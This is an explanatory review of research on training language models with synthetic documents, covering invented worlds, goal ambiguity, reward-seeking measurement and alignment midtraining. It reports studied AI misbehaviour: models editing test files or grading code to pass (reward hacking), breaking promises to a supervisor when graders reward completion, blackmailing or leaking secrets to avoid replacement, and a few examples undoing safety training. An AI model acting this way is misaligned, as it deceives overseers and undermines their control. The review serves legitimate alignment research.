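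The fantasy test also doesn't show how the model found the historical loopholes, because the researchers rewrote only the planted ones as fantasy. In a setting based on US drug patents, the model found loopholes in the same order that a 2003 law and a 2013 court ruling had addressed them. It could have learned about both from its training text. Rewriting the historical settings as fantasy would better test how much the 61% depends on memory.

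When the researchers bluntly asked a model to hack the system, it refused much more often in the realistic versions than in the fantasy ones, even though both had the same planted loopholes. A refusal rate measured in a fantasy world would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in a realistic one.

### From synthetic biographies to real training

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used an invented world to find a mechanism and then looked for it in ordinary training. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the second fine-tuning, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

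To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was 96%, even when the retraining came after all the training on new people. The retraining questions contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must still have stored those facts. It had mostly lost the ability to use them to answer questions, which is why Zheng and colleagues call the forgetting "spurious". Zucchet and colleagues had attributed a similar collapse to overwritten facts, so a fall in accuracy is not enough on its own to identify the cause.

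The early damage came largely from changes in the model's lowest layers. Keeping the lowest seven fixed during training and stopping training early raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned the facts about the new people almost perfectly. Mixing in 20% of the old data reached 77%, but it requires keeping that data.

The researchers then tried freezing layers in four kinds of training on real material:

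| Training | No layers frozen | Best result | Layers frozen for best result | Six layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples that undo safety training (harmful requests answered, lower is better) | 99.8% | 1.2% | 6 | 1.2% |
| Eight varied tasks in sequence (test score) | 47.4 | 53.2 | 3 | 51.9 |
| Ten rounds of edits to facts (successful edits) | 62.5% | 70.9% | 1, after the first round | 51.5% |
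| Ten rounds of new concepts (accuracy on trained questions) | 36.0% | 42.2% | 2, after the first round | 30.3% |

Freezing some number of layers helped in every case, which suggests that a mechanism similar to the one in the biographies also operates in real training. The recommended number of layers did not carry over. In both tasks that added new facts, the models did worse with six layers frozen than with none, although the biography model had learned about 20,000 new people with seven frozen. The best results also somewhat overstate the benefit, because they were selected after several settings had been compared.

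A separate test on the safety-trained model supports the same explanation. After the ten harmful examples reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to teach safe behaviour from nothing, but nobody knows exactly what this model had learned earlier, so the evidence is weaker than for the biographies.

### Why procedures transfer better than limits

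A procedure such as finding one fact and using it to look up the next works the same way whatever the names are, which is probably why practice with fictional families helps models answer questions based on Wikipedia. A limit measured in an invented world also depends on how familiar the material is, what help the model has and how it was trained. Without written reasoning, Llama could not combine two invented facts in Balesni and colleagues' experiments, but it sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real.

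An invented world can therefore suggest where a model will struggle, but researchers need a matching test on real material before they apply numbers measured there to real tasks. SynthWorlds provides such a test for facts in documents. A matching test is harder to build for facts stored in a model's weights, because researchers would have to know how often, and in what forms, the model had read each real fact.

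## Telling apart two goals that fit the same training data

The tests so far check a model's answers against the record of an invented world. Goals are harder to measure because researchers must infer them from what a model does, and the same action can serve several goals, as it did for the island's ferry clerk. Adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't reveal which goal was behind the action.

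The problem also arises outside invented worlds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two examples. A game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, which looked the same during training. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray. Both programs behaved correctly on their training cases for a reason their designers had not intended.

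In an invented world, researchers can create this ambiguity on purpose and then resolve it. They train one copy of a model on documents that describe one goal, and another copy on documents that describe a rival goal. They then fine-tune both copies on the same demonstrations, which fit either goal, and test them in situations where the two goals lead to different choices. If the copies choose differently, the documents must be the cause. A control copy, trained on unrelated text before the same fine-tuning, shows the effect of the demonstrations alone.

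### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) tested this with cheese preferences. The researchers wrote two versions of a Model Spec, a document that describes how a developer's model should behave. Both versions included the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but the reason given in one was that people should favour affordable things, and in the other that people should favour American things.

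The researchers trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents, one on documents about the affordability spec and the other on documents about the America spec. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences. In tests on subjects the conversations had not covered, such as art, transport and fashion, the copy with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper things. The copy with the America spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The experiment used four training runs with different random seeds.

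Both copies were trained on the same conversations, so the conversations can't explain this difference. But the documents might have produced it on their own, since a model trained on a lot of praise for American things may start to favour them. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models that were trained on the documents but had general assistant training instead of the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the conversations did contribute.

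Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and measured that contribution directly. If T is how strongly a model expresses a value, the combined effect is

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

The result is positive if documents and conversations together do more than the sum of their separate effects.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
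| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve results are clearly above zero. Gemma's result for America is marginal, and the other five can't be distinguished from zero. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the America documents led to stronger pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. Some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, so the repeat was only approximate, and each result comes from a single training run. Even so, there is better evidence that the documents change a model's values than that they control what it learns from ambiguous demonstrations.

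### A clerk with a charter and a price list

Baines and colleagues run their main experiments in Dispatch, their invented world of trading runs, where AI clerks assign each run to a crew. A clerk's goal can be either to follow the Qalvori Charter, which never mentions cost, or to choose the crew with the lowest quote. The lowest quote gives the highest profit because the payment for each run is fixed.

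Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if its skill is at least equal to the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs this week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs this year. Ties go to the crew that has waited the most days since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals this quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank. No two crews have the same rank, so the charter selects exactly one crew if any qualify.

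In one training example, a run needs three sailors for five days and pays 700 coins. It has a difficulty of 4 and requires a specialty in tide timing. Five crews are available. All have the specialty, have done fewer than three runs this week, and are tied on runs this year, days waited and deferrals.

| Crew | Skill | Starting fee | Daily rate per sailor | Specialty fee | Total quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
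| Kest | 5 | 40 | 20 | 65 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 235 | 15 | 50 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 245 | 30 | 100 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 245 | 35 | 45 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 105 | 45 | 110 | 890 |

Three sailors for five days makes 15 daily payments, so Kest's quote is 40 + 15 × 20 + 65 = 405 coins. Kest is the cheapest crew and the only one skilled enough to qualify, so a clerk with either goal would choose it.

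Raising Kest's starting fee from 40 coins to 400 would turn this example into a conflict test. Kest's quote would be 765 coins, so a clerk who wanted the lowest price would choose Uvara at 510, but the charter would still require Kest. Kest would cost 1.5 times as much as Uvara, about the average ratio in the real tests. Because the charter's rules don't depend on cost, a program can generate as many cases as the researchers need, whether the two goals agree or conflict.

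For each goal, the researchers made about 47.5 million tokens of documents such as incident reports, memos and blog posts. To keep the two collections comparable, they had a language model plan the titles and audiences without seeing either goal. Another model then wrote each planned document twice, once for each goal.

Their largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion weights. The researchers trained one copy on four passes through the charter documents, totaling 190 million tokens, and did the same for another copy with the price documents. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, and trained a control copy on ordinary text alone. All three copies then had general assistant training on 100 million tokens, followed by 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations in which the replies named the chosen crew without giving a reason.

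The table gives the percentage of conflict tests in which each copy chose the charter's crew, followed by the percentage in which it chose the cheapest crew. The remaining replies named another crew or were unreadable.

| Documents read first | No demonstrations | All ambiguous | 2% favour price | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Ordinary text only | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
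| Price | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

After identical ambiguous demonstrations, the copy trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on documents about prices followed it 5% of the time. By the subtraction used for the cheese experiment, the documents and demonstrations together increased how often the model followed the charter by (90 − 37) − (33 − 16) = 36 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. This figure is rough because 57% of the control's replies were unreadable before the demonstrations.

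The effect also depended on model size and the amount of text. The documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model at any amount tested. In the 12-billion-parameter model, charter choices rose from 18% after 1 million tokens of charter documents to 65% after 50 million. GLM did no better with a billion tokens than with 190 million.

Most of these results come from one training run each, and the controls give a rough idea of how much chance could affect them. The four controls for the 27-billion-weight Gemma model differed mainly in how much ordinary text they were trained on, yet their charter choices ranged from 26% to 43%. A ten-point difference between two models could therefore easily be due to chance, but a difference between 90% and 5% could not.

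### What 164 demonstrations changed

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with conflict cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew. The copy that had read the charter documents now followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In the reverse test, the copy that had read the price documents was given 164 conflict cases in which the clerk followed the charter. It then chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

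The paper describes this as a reversal in both directions, but the copy trained on price documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew, by 46% to 38%. Its documents also gave it considerable resistance to the 164 demonstrations, which raised the control's charter choices to 77%, about twice the copy's 38%. The charter documents gave much less resistance. The copy trained on them chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the control.

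The 2% of demonstrations that conflict with the charter are enough to make the training data unambiguous. Choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 demonstrations, while following the charter fits only 8,028. A model that switches to price has therefore learned the only one of the two goals that fits all the data. This is still bad news for a developer who hopes that documents about good values will protect a model from a few mistakes in its later training.

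Another experiment is harder to explain this way. In it, 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured price. Neither goal fits all the demonstrations, and they support both equally, so only the documents favour one over the other. Most of the documents' effect still disappeared, possibly because the model learned to imitate a clerk who sometimes follows the charter and sometimes goes by price.

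The researchers also varied the price gap between the charter's crew and the cheapest crew. After purely ambiguous demonstrations, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter about equally often whatever the gap. After the 164 price demonstrations, it followed the charter much less often as the gap grew. Its choices seem to have come to depend on both cost and the charter, which would not happen if training had simply erased what it had learned about the charter.

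### Endorsing the charter without following it

The copy that chose price could still discuss the charter well. Baines and colleagues compared it with the copy that had received only ambiguous demonstrations, using a multiple-choice quiz on the charter's rules and open questions about how to choose a crew. They also asked about situations outside Dispatch, such as one where a fairness policy entitled a supplier to the next order but another supplier was cheaper. The two copies scored almost the same on knowing the charter, reciting it and preferring rules to profit. Interviewing them would not have revealed that the copy that chose price followed the charter in 13% of conflict tests, while the other followed it in 90%.

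Reminders also made no significant difference in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, whether the prompt told it to act as a dispatcher or named the charter and told it to follow it. The model made significantly more charter choices only when the prompt listed the charter's rules.

Knowledge of the charter also had less effect on a model's choices when reinforcement learning replaced the demonstrations. The researchers compared the two methods in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, using ambiguous cases for both. After imitating demonstrations, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 percentage points, and every copy chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

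This may have happened because a model gets the full reward in an ambiguous case whichever of the two goals it follows. If it already tends to choose the cheapest crew, the reward in these cases does not discourage that tendency.

When the model reasoned in writing, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have read in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

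### Rules that no demonstration used

A goal is most useful if it leads a model to act well in situations that its training never demonstrated. To test this, Baines and colleagues used demonstrations in which two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, never decided the answer. The documents still covered all seven rules. This time every demonstration was a conflict case in which the clerk followed the charter, so the goal was clear.

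All the models, including the controls, learned the other five rules almost perfectly. On cases that depended on the two missing rules, the charter documents raised GLM's score from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-weight Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. GLM clearly learned something from reading about these rules, but it still failed to choose the charter's crew in nearly half the cases. Gemma's gain of 11 points is smaller than the spread among the controls on the main test, so it could be partly due to chance.

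Some of this gain came from worked examples in the documents. One memo describes four crews tied on runs this year and days waited. A clerk wrongly assigned the run to the crew with the lowest registry number, and a supervisor reassigned it to the crew with the most deferrals. The memo is almost a demonstration written in prose. Replacing the examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions of the same length shrank the gain in both models.

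One experiment with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model used charter documents without the worked examples for each rule. After ambiguous demonstrations, the model made the charter's choice 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% in the control. About two-thirds of the documents' effect therefore depended on the examples. Removing the examples from the price documents made almost no difference, perhaps because choosing the lowest total needs less explanation than following a charter with seven rules.

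This limits the method's practical value, because developers want documents to guide a model in situations they can't foresee, and they can't write worked examples of those.

A similar limit appeared in Python 4, a fictional version of the programming language Python. Every line ends with two semicolons, functions can't return values, and the truth values are True, False and Perhaps. Python 4 has no competing goals, so it tests only whether models apply rules they have read about. The demonstrations covered four rules, including the double semicolons and counting list positions from 1. They omitted four others, including writing AND in capitals and putting an underscore in large numbers, as in 1_000.

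The table shows how often models used each group of rules on problems designed to require those rules. The larger training set had 1,024 examples, about 90% of which were Python 4 programs.

| Model | Rules | Documents only | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12B | Demonstrated | 16.0% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 4, 12B | Not demonstrated | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | Demonstrated | 38.7% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
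| Gemma 4, 31B | Not demonstrated | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Demonstrated | 75.8% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Not demonstrated | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

The documents had taught the undemonstrated rules quite well, since models that had not read the documents almost never used those rules. Training on the other four rules then made the models that had read the documents use the undemonstrated rules less. The demonstration programs never broke or needed the undemonstrated rules. The models may have learned that Python 4 is ordinary Python with four changes, or they may have forgotten some of what they had read.

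After the demonstrations, the models solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules, but they almost always did so without using those rules. For example, they multiplied matrices with nested lists instead of Python 4's built-in operator. A score based only on whether the programs worked would have hidden these workarounds.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model that could reason in writing. Use of the undemonstrated rules rose this time but levelled off at about 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%. The model had very rarely used either set of rules before this training, so the training had less to undo.

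Baines and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough public evidence that training on such documents can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI. Their results justify that caution. The collapse after 164 price demonstrations appeared in GLM and in Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion weights, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But nearly all the evidence about competing goals comes from Dispatch, a simple task with short answers. The researchers also acknowledge that AI companies may have better ways to write the documents and train on them. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can fail than of how often it does in practice.

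### Changing what a model believes about its reward

In Dispatch, the researchers chose the goal and then checked whether the model had learned it. People who audit a finished model, by contrast, can see what it does but don't know why. To find out, Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs and leave its goal alone. If a model does something because it expects a reward, its behaviour should change once it believes that something else earns the reward.

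Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A model that writes good code to help its users and a model that writes good code to get a high score from the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

The simplest test would be to describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models can be suspicious of claims made there, according to OpenAI, whose staff worked on the study. In one such test, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning to put beliefs about these preferences into the model's weights.

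The first version of the experiment changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and it failed. One model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it was given documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain code style, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. An observer might have wrongly concluded that the model cared about EU law. Similarly, a model that wants to help users may assume that they also like the style the grader rewards, and so adopt it.

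To prevent this, the final version sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model reads that the grader G prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, while the developer D prefers the alternative, written ¬f. Another copy reads the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the feature, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, a negative gap means it sides with the developer, and a gap near zero means neither preference has much more influence than the other. A rate close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the researchers usually replace each R with its log-odds, ln[R/(1 − R)], before subtracting.

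Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens of documents that described what the authorities reward but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the gap could not come from a model imitating a character in the text. About half of the Dispatch documents, by contrast, did contain worked examples.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues made three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. They trained one copy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training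 to please users had been the least successful of the three. The method is therefore more reliable for showing that a model has changed than for ranking which authorities it favours at one moment.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They first tested harmless choices of coding style. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

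They next tested the earliest and latest versions on honesty. In this task, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its work without breaking the promise. One copy of each version had read that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

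| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version favored the grader's preference much more strongly, whatever that preference was. In one case, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would check only whether the tests passed, and broke its commitment.

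The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make it less honest. The other copy became much more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading the documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report.

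The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded for passing coding tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the stronger reward-seeker of the two. This agreement is useful support because Højmark and colleagues had not trained these models, and their documents never mentioned how the models cheated.

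Baines and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Vella Zarb and others that implants knowledge in models to tell apart motivations that would otherwise lead to the same behaviour.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. A new model that shows no gap may not be seeking reward, or it may not have learned or recalled what the documents taught.

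A commenter in the forum discussion *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* objects that safety training might have made the models side with OpenAI's leadership, and that a strict company policy on quotation marks is an odd thing to believe in. These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to released models, but they are weaker objections to the comparison between early and late versions, since neither had received safety training and both had been given the same odd documents.

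The method also cannot distinguish some goals. A model may pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself, or because a low score would lead its developers to change it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model follows the grader when it is being graded. Separating them would take another conflict test, in which the grader still gives a score but the score can no longer affect the model.

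## Do goals taught through fiction hold in realistic tasks?

In Dispatch, the conflict tests closely resembled the training examples. Developers hope that invented documents will also affect behavior in tasks unlike them, so that a model that has read about honest AIs will later be honest while repairing code or handling a company's email. Researchers have tested this with tasks that vary widely in how closely they resemble the documents, and their results conflict.

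### Documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025) had an Anthropic model write two collections of documents about Claude, the company's assistant. One is set in a fictional world where Claude often reward hacks, and the other in one where it does what users want and never cheats. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it. The researchers trained several base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, on either 150 million tokens about the cheating Claude or 92 million about the honest one.

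They then gave the models tasks that reward cheating. One task was to list possible donors to a political campaign, and the list was scored only on how many people it named and how rich they were. A model cheated if it padded the list with people who had no apparent interest in donating. The largest model cheated in 4.7% of responses before reading any documents, 9.1% after reading about the cheating Claude and 3.5% after reading about the honest one. These rates are rough because some of the criteria were vague, such as whether a description used pretentious language.

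The models' written reasoning gives clearer evidence. The largest model reasoned about maximizing its reward in 0.5% of responses at first. This rose to 7.3% after the documents about cheating and to 2.2% after the documents about the honest Claude. The increase to 2.2% probably happened because some of the honest Claude documents presented following the user's wishes as the best way to earn reward.

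More serious cheating was rare. Hu and colleagues gave a smaller model, Haiku, programming problems along with grading code that it could overwrite. After brief training that rewarded only answer format, the copy previously trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the grading code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a copy without the document training.

More realistic assistant training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception. Some milder effects survived. The documents about the honest Claude still reduced cheating after reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, but not after supervised training on conversations.

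An effect that seems to have disappeared may also return. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models to be helpful, and the models then showed very little reward-seeking. After further reinforcement learning on toy tasks that encouraged cheating, all the models cheated more, but those that had originally read about the cheating Claude became much more reward-seeking than the others. A test given just after the helpfulness training would have missed this difference.

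### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

The web contains many stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or resist being shut down. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned when it goes against what a model's developers intend. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that a model may behave this way because it has learned from its training text that AIs do.

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They first had Claude write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Other models then wrote thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources.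 In these documents, which include news stories, research papers and film plots, an AI faces a similar choice. The AIs choose well in one version of the documents and badly in the other. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

The generated documents made up about 1% of the training text. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before assistant training.

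| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model worse is weaker. A model that chose randomly between the two actions would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% might mean only that the model had lost a slight preference for behaving well. The score did not rise on the textbook questions. The drop after removing discussion of AI is better evidence that ordinary web text has some harmful influence.

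All four models then received the same assistant training, which included some safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model exposed to text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model exposed to text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

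Developers may not need to add the documents throughout pretraining. When the researchers added them only in a final stage, using about a tenth as many tokens, the misalignment rate after assistant training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they included the documents from the start.

These tests still resembled the documents. In each, the model made a single choice between two described actions, and the models were too small for long tasks with tools. The cost of pretraining also limited the researchers to one run of each kind, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

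### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. They then used supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering to teach all three to reason. They left out safety training so that it would not hide or strengthen the documents' effect.

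As expected, the copy trained on text about good AIs did best on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, and the copy trained on text about bad AIs did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in more realistic conversations. OpenAI used seven sets of chat tests, one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw deceptive replies. On five sets, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored similarly. The copy that read about good AIs did better in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The copy that read about bad AIs did better on difficult questions about human well-being, such as those with long-term consequences.

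The researchers also tested the models as agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving one reply. Some tests gave a model the chance to break rules secretly. Others set impossible programming problems, so a model could pass only by cheating. The copy that had read about good AIs did best on tests of whether a model would falsify logs or collude with another AI, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. The three copies' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

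OpenAI tentatively suggests that reading about AI safety may matter more than whether the AIs in the documents behave well, because both copies that had read documents did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. It also suggests that examples of failure may help a model learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. That would be surprising, since the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and not good conduct, but scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved as it went on. On tests very different from the documents, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the choice of documents.

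The experiment used only one kind of document, added at one point in training, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The researchers also warn that such documents might teach a model to recognize tests instead of improving its behaviour.

### Written principles and the reasons for them

Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, had more success with documents that explain how a particular model should behave. They wrote a Model Spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, why a good end may not justify harmful means, and why a model might calmly accept its own impermanence. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about this spec, then on short conversations in which an assistant follows it.

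In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and reads in its messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by taking a harmful action, such as leaking company secrets. Training on both the documents and demonstrations with written reasoning lowered the rate of such actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. The demonstrations alone lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%, and the documents alone also lowered them much less than the combination did. These rates are averages over four training runs.

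The documents help less as the number of demonstrations grows. Training on 41 million tokens of documents let Qwen2.5 do equally well with about one-fortieth as many demonstrations. But with up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful actions whether or not it was trained on the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

The reasons a spec gives for its rules also matter. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explanations to 2%.

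*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes similar work on Anthropic's own models. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that live up to the constitution. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. After training on these and some general conversation data, the model's rate of blackmail in the test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. The training data included no demonstrations of how to behave in such a scenario, so this is unusually strong evidence that documents can affect behaviour far from their subject.

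Another experiment used demonstrations, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to reach its goal by unethical means. This lowered its average rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset to 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. The same improvement took just 3 million tokens of a quite different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The quality of the advice was essential, because the rate was still 19% without a final rewrite to match the constitution.

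Kutasov and colleagues then put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour. The versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. The researchers don't claim that this would protect a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more mixed results. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, and on conversations that demonstrate them. They tested it as a therapist to a client with delusions, as an agent under pressure to break rules, in the scenario where it might be replaced, and against an AI auditor that tried over five turns to make it violate a trait. Training on the conversations helped on all four tests, and training on the documents helped on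 most of them, often adding to the effect of the conversations.

Google DeepMind reached this result after many weeks of failed attempts. Early models could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation, much like the Dispatch clerk that endorsed its charter and then chose the cheapest crew. Some also lost general abilities, which can distort the tests. For example, a model that can no longer use its tools may appear to be refusing a harmful action. Google DeepMind also used the auditor test to improve the method, so success on that test is weaker evidence than success on the others.

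### Preparing a model for bad training data

A developer might also use documents to protect a model from flaws in its later training. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice, can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine the bad behaviour to a quarantine mode, named by a new token they added to a model's vocabulary. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs may behave badly in this mode for research purposes but behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt that put it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the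 token.

A 120-billion-parameter model that had read the documents gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but had not read them. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless features of the training replies, such as being in German or Shakespearean English, still carried over to some degree, so the model had not discarded everything it learned in quarantine mode.

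The meaning given to "quarantine mode" explains only part of this effect. In other versions of the documents, quarantine mode made an AI relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect on it. These versions lowered broad misalignment by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. Unsafe behaviour was also not fully confined to prompts with the special token. Dangerous advice rose from 21% to 51% when the prompt described the model as being "in quarantine mode" in ordinary English.

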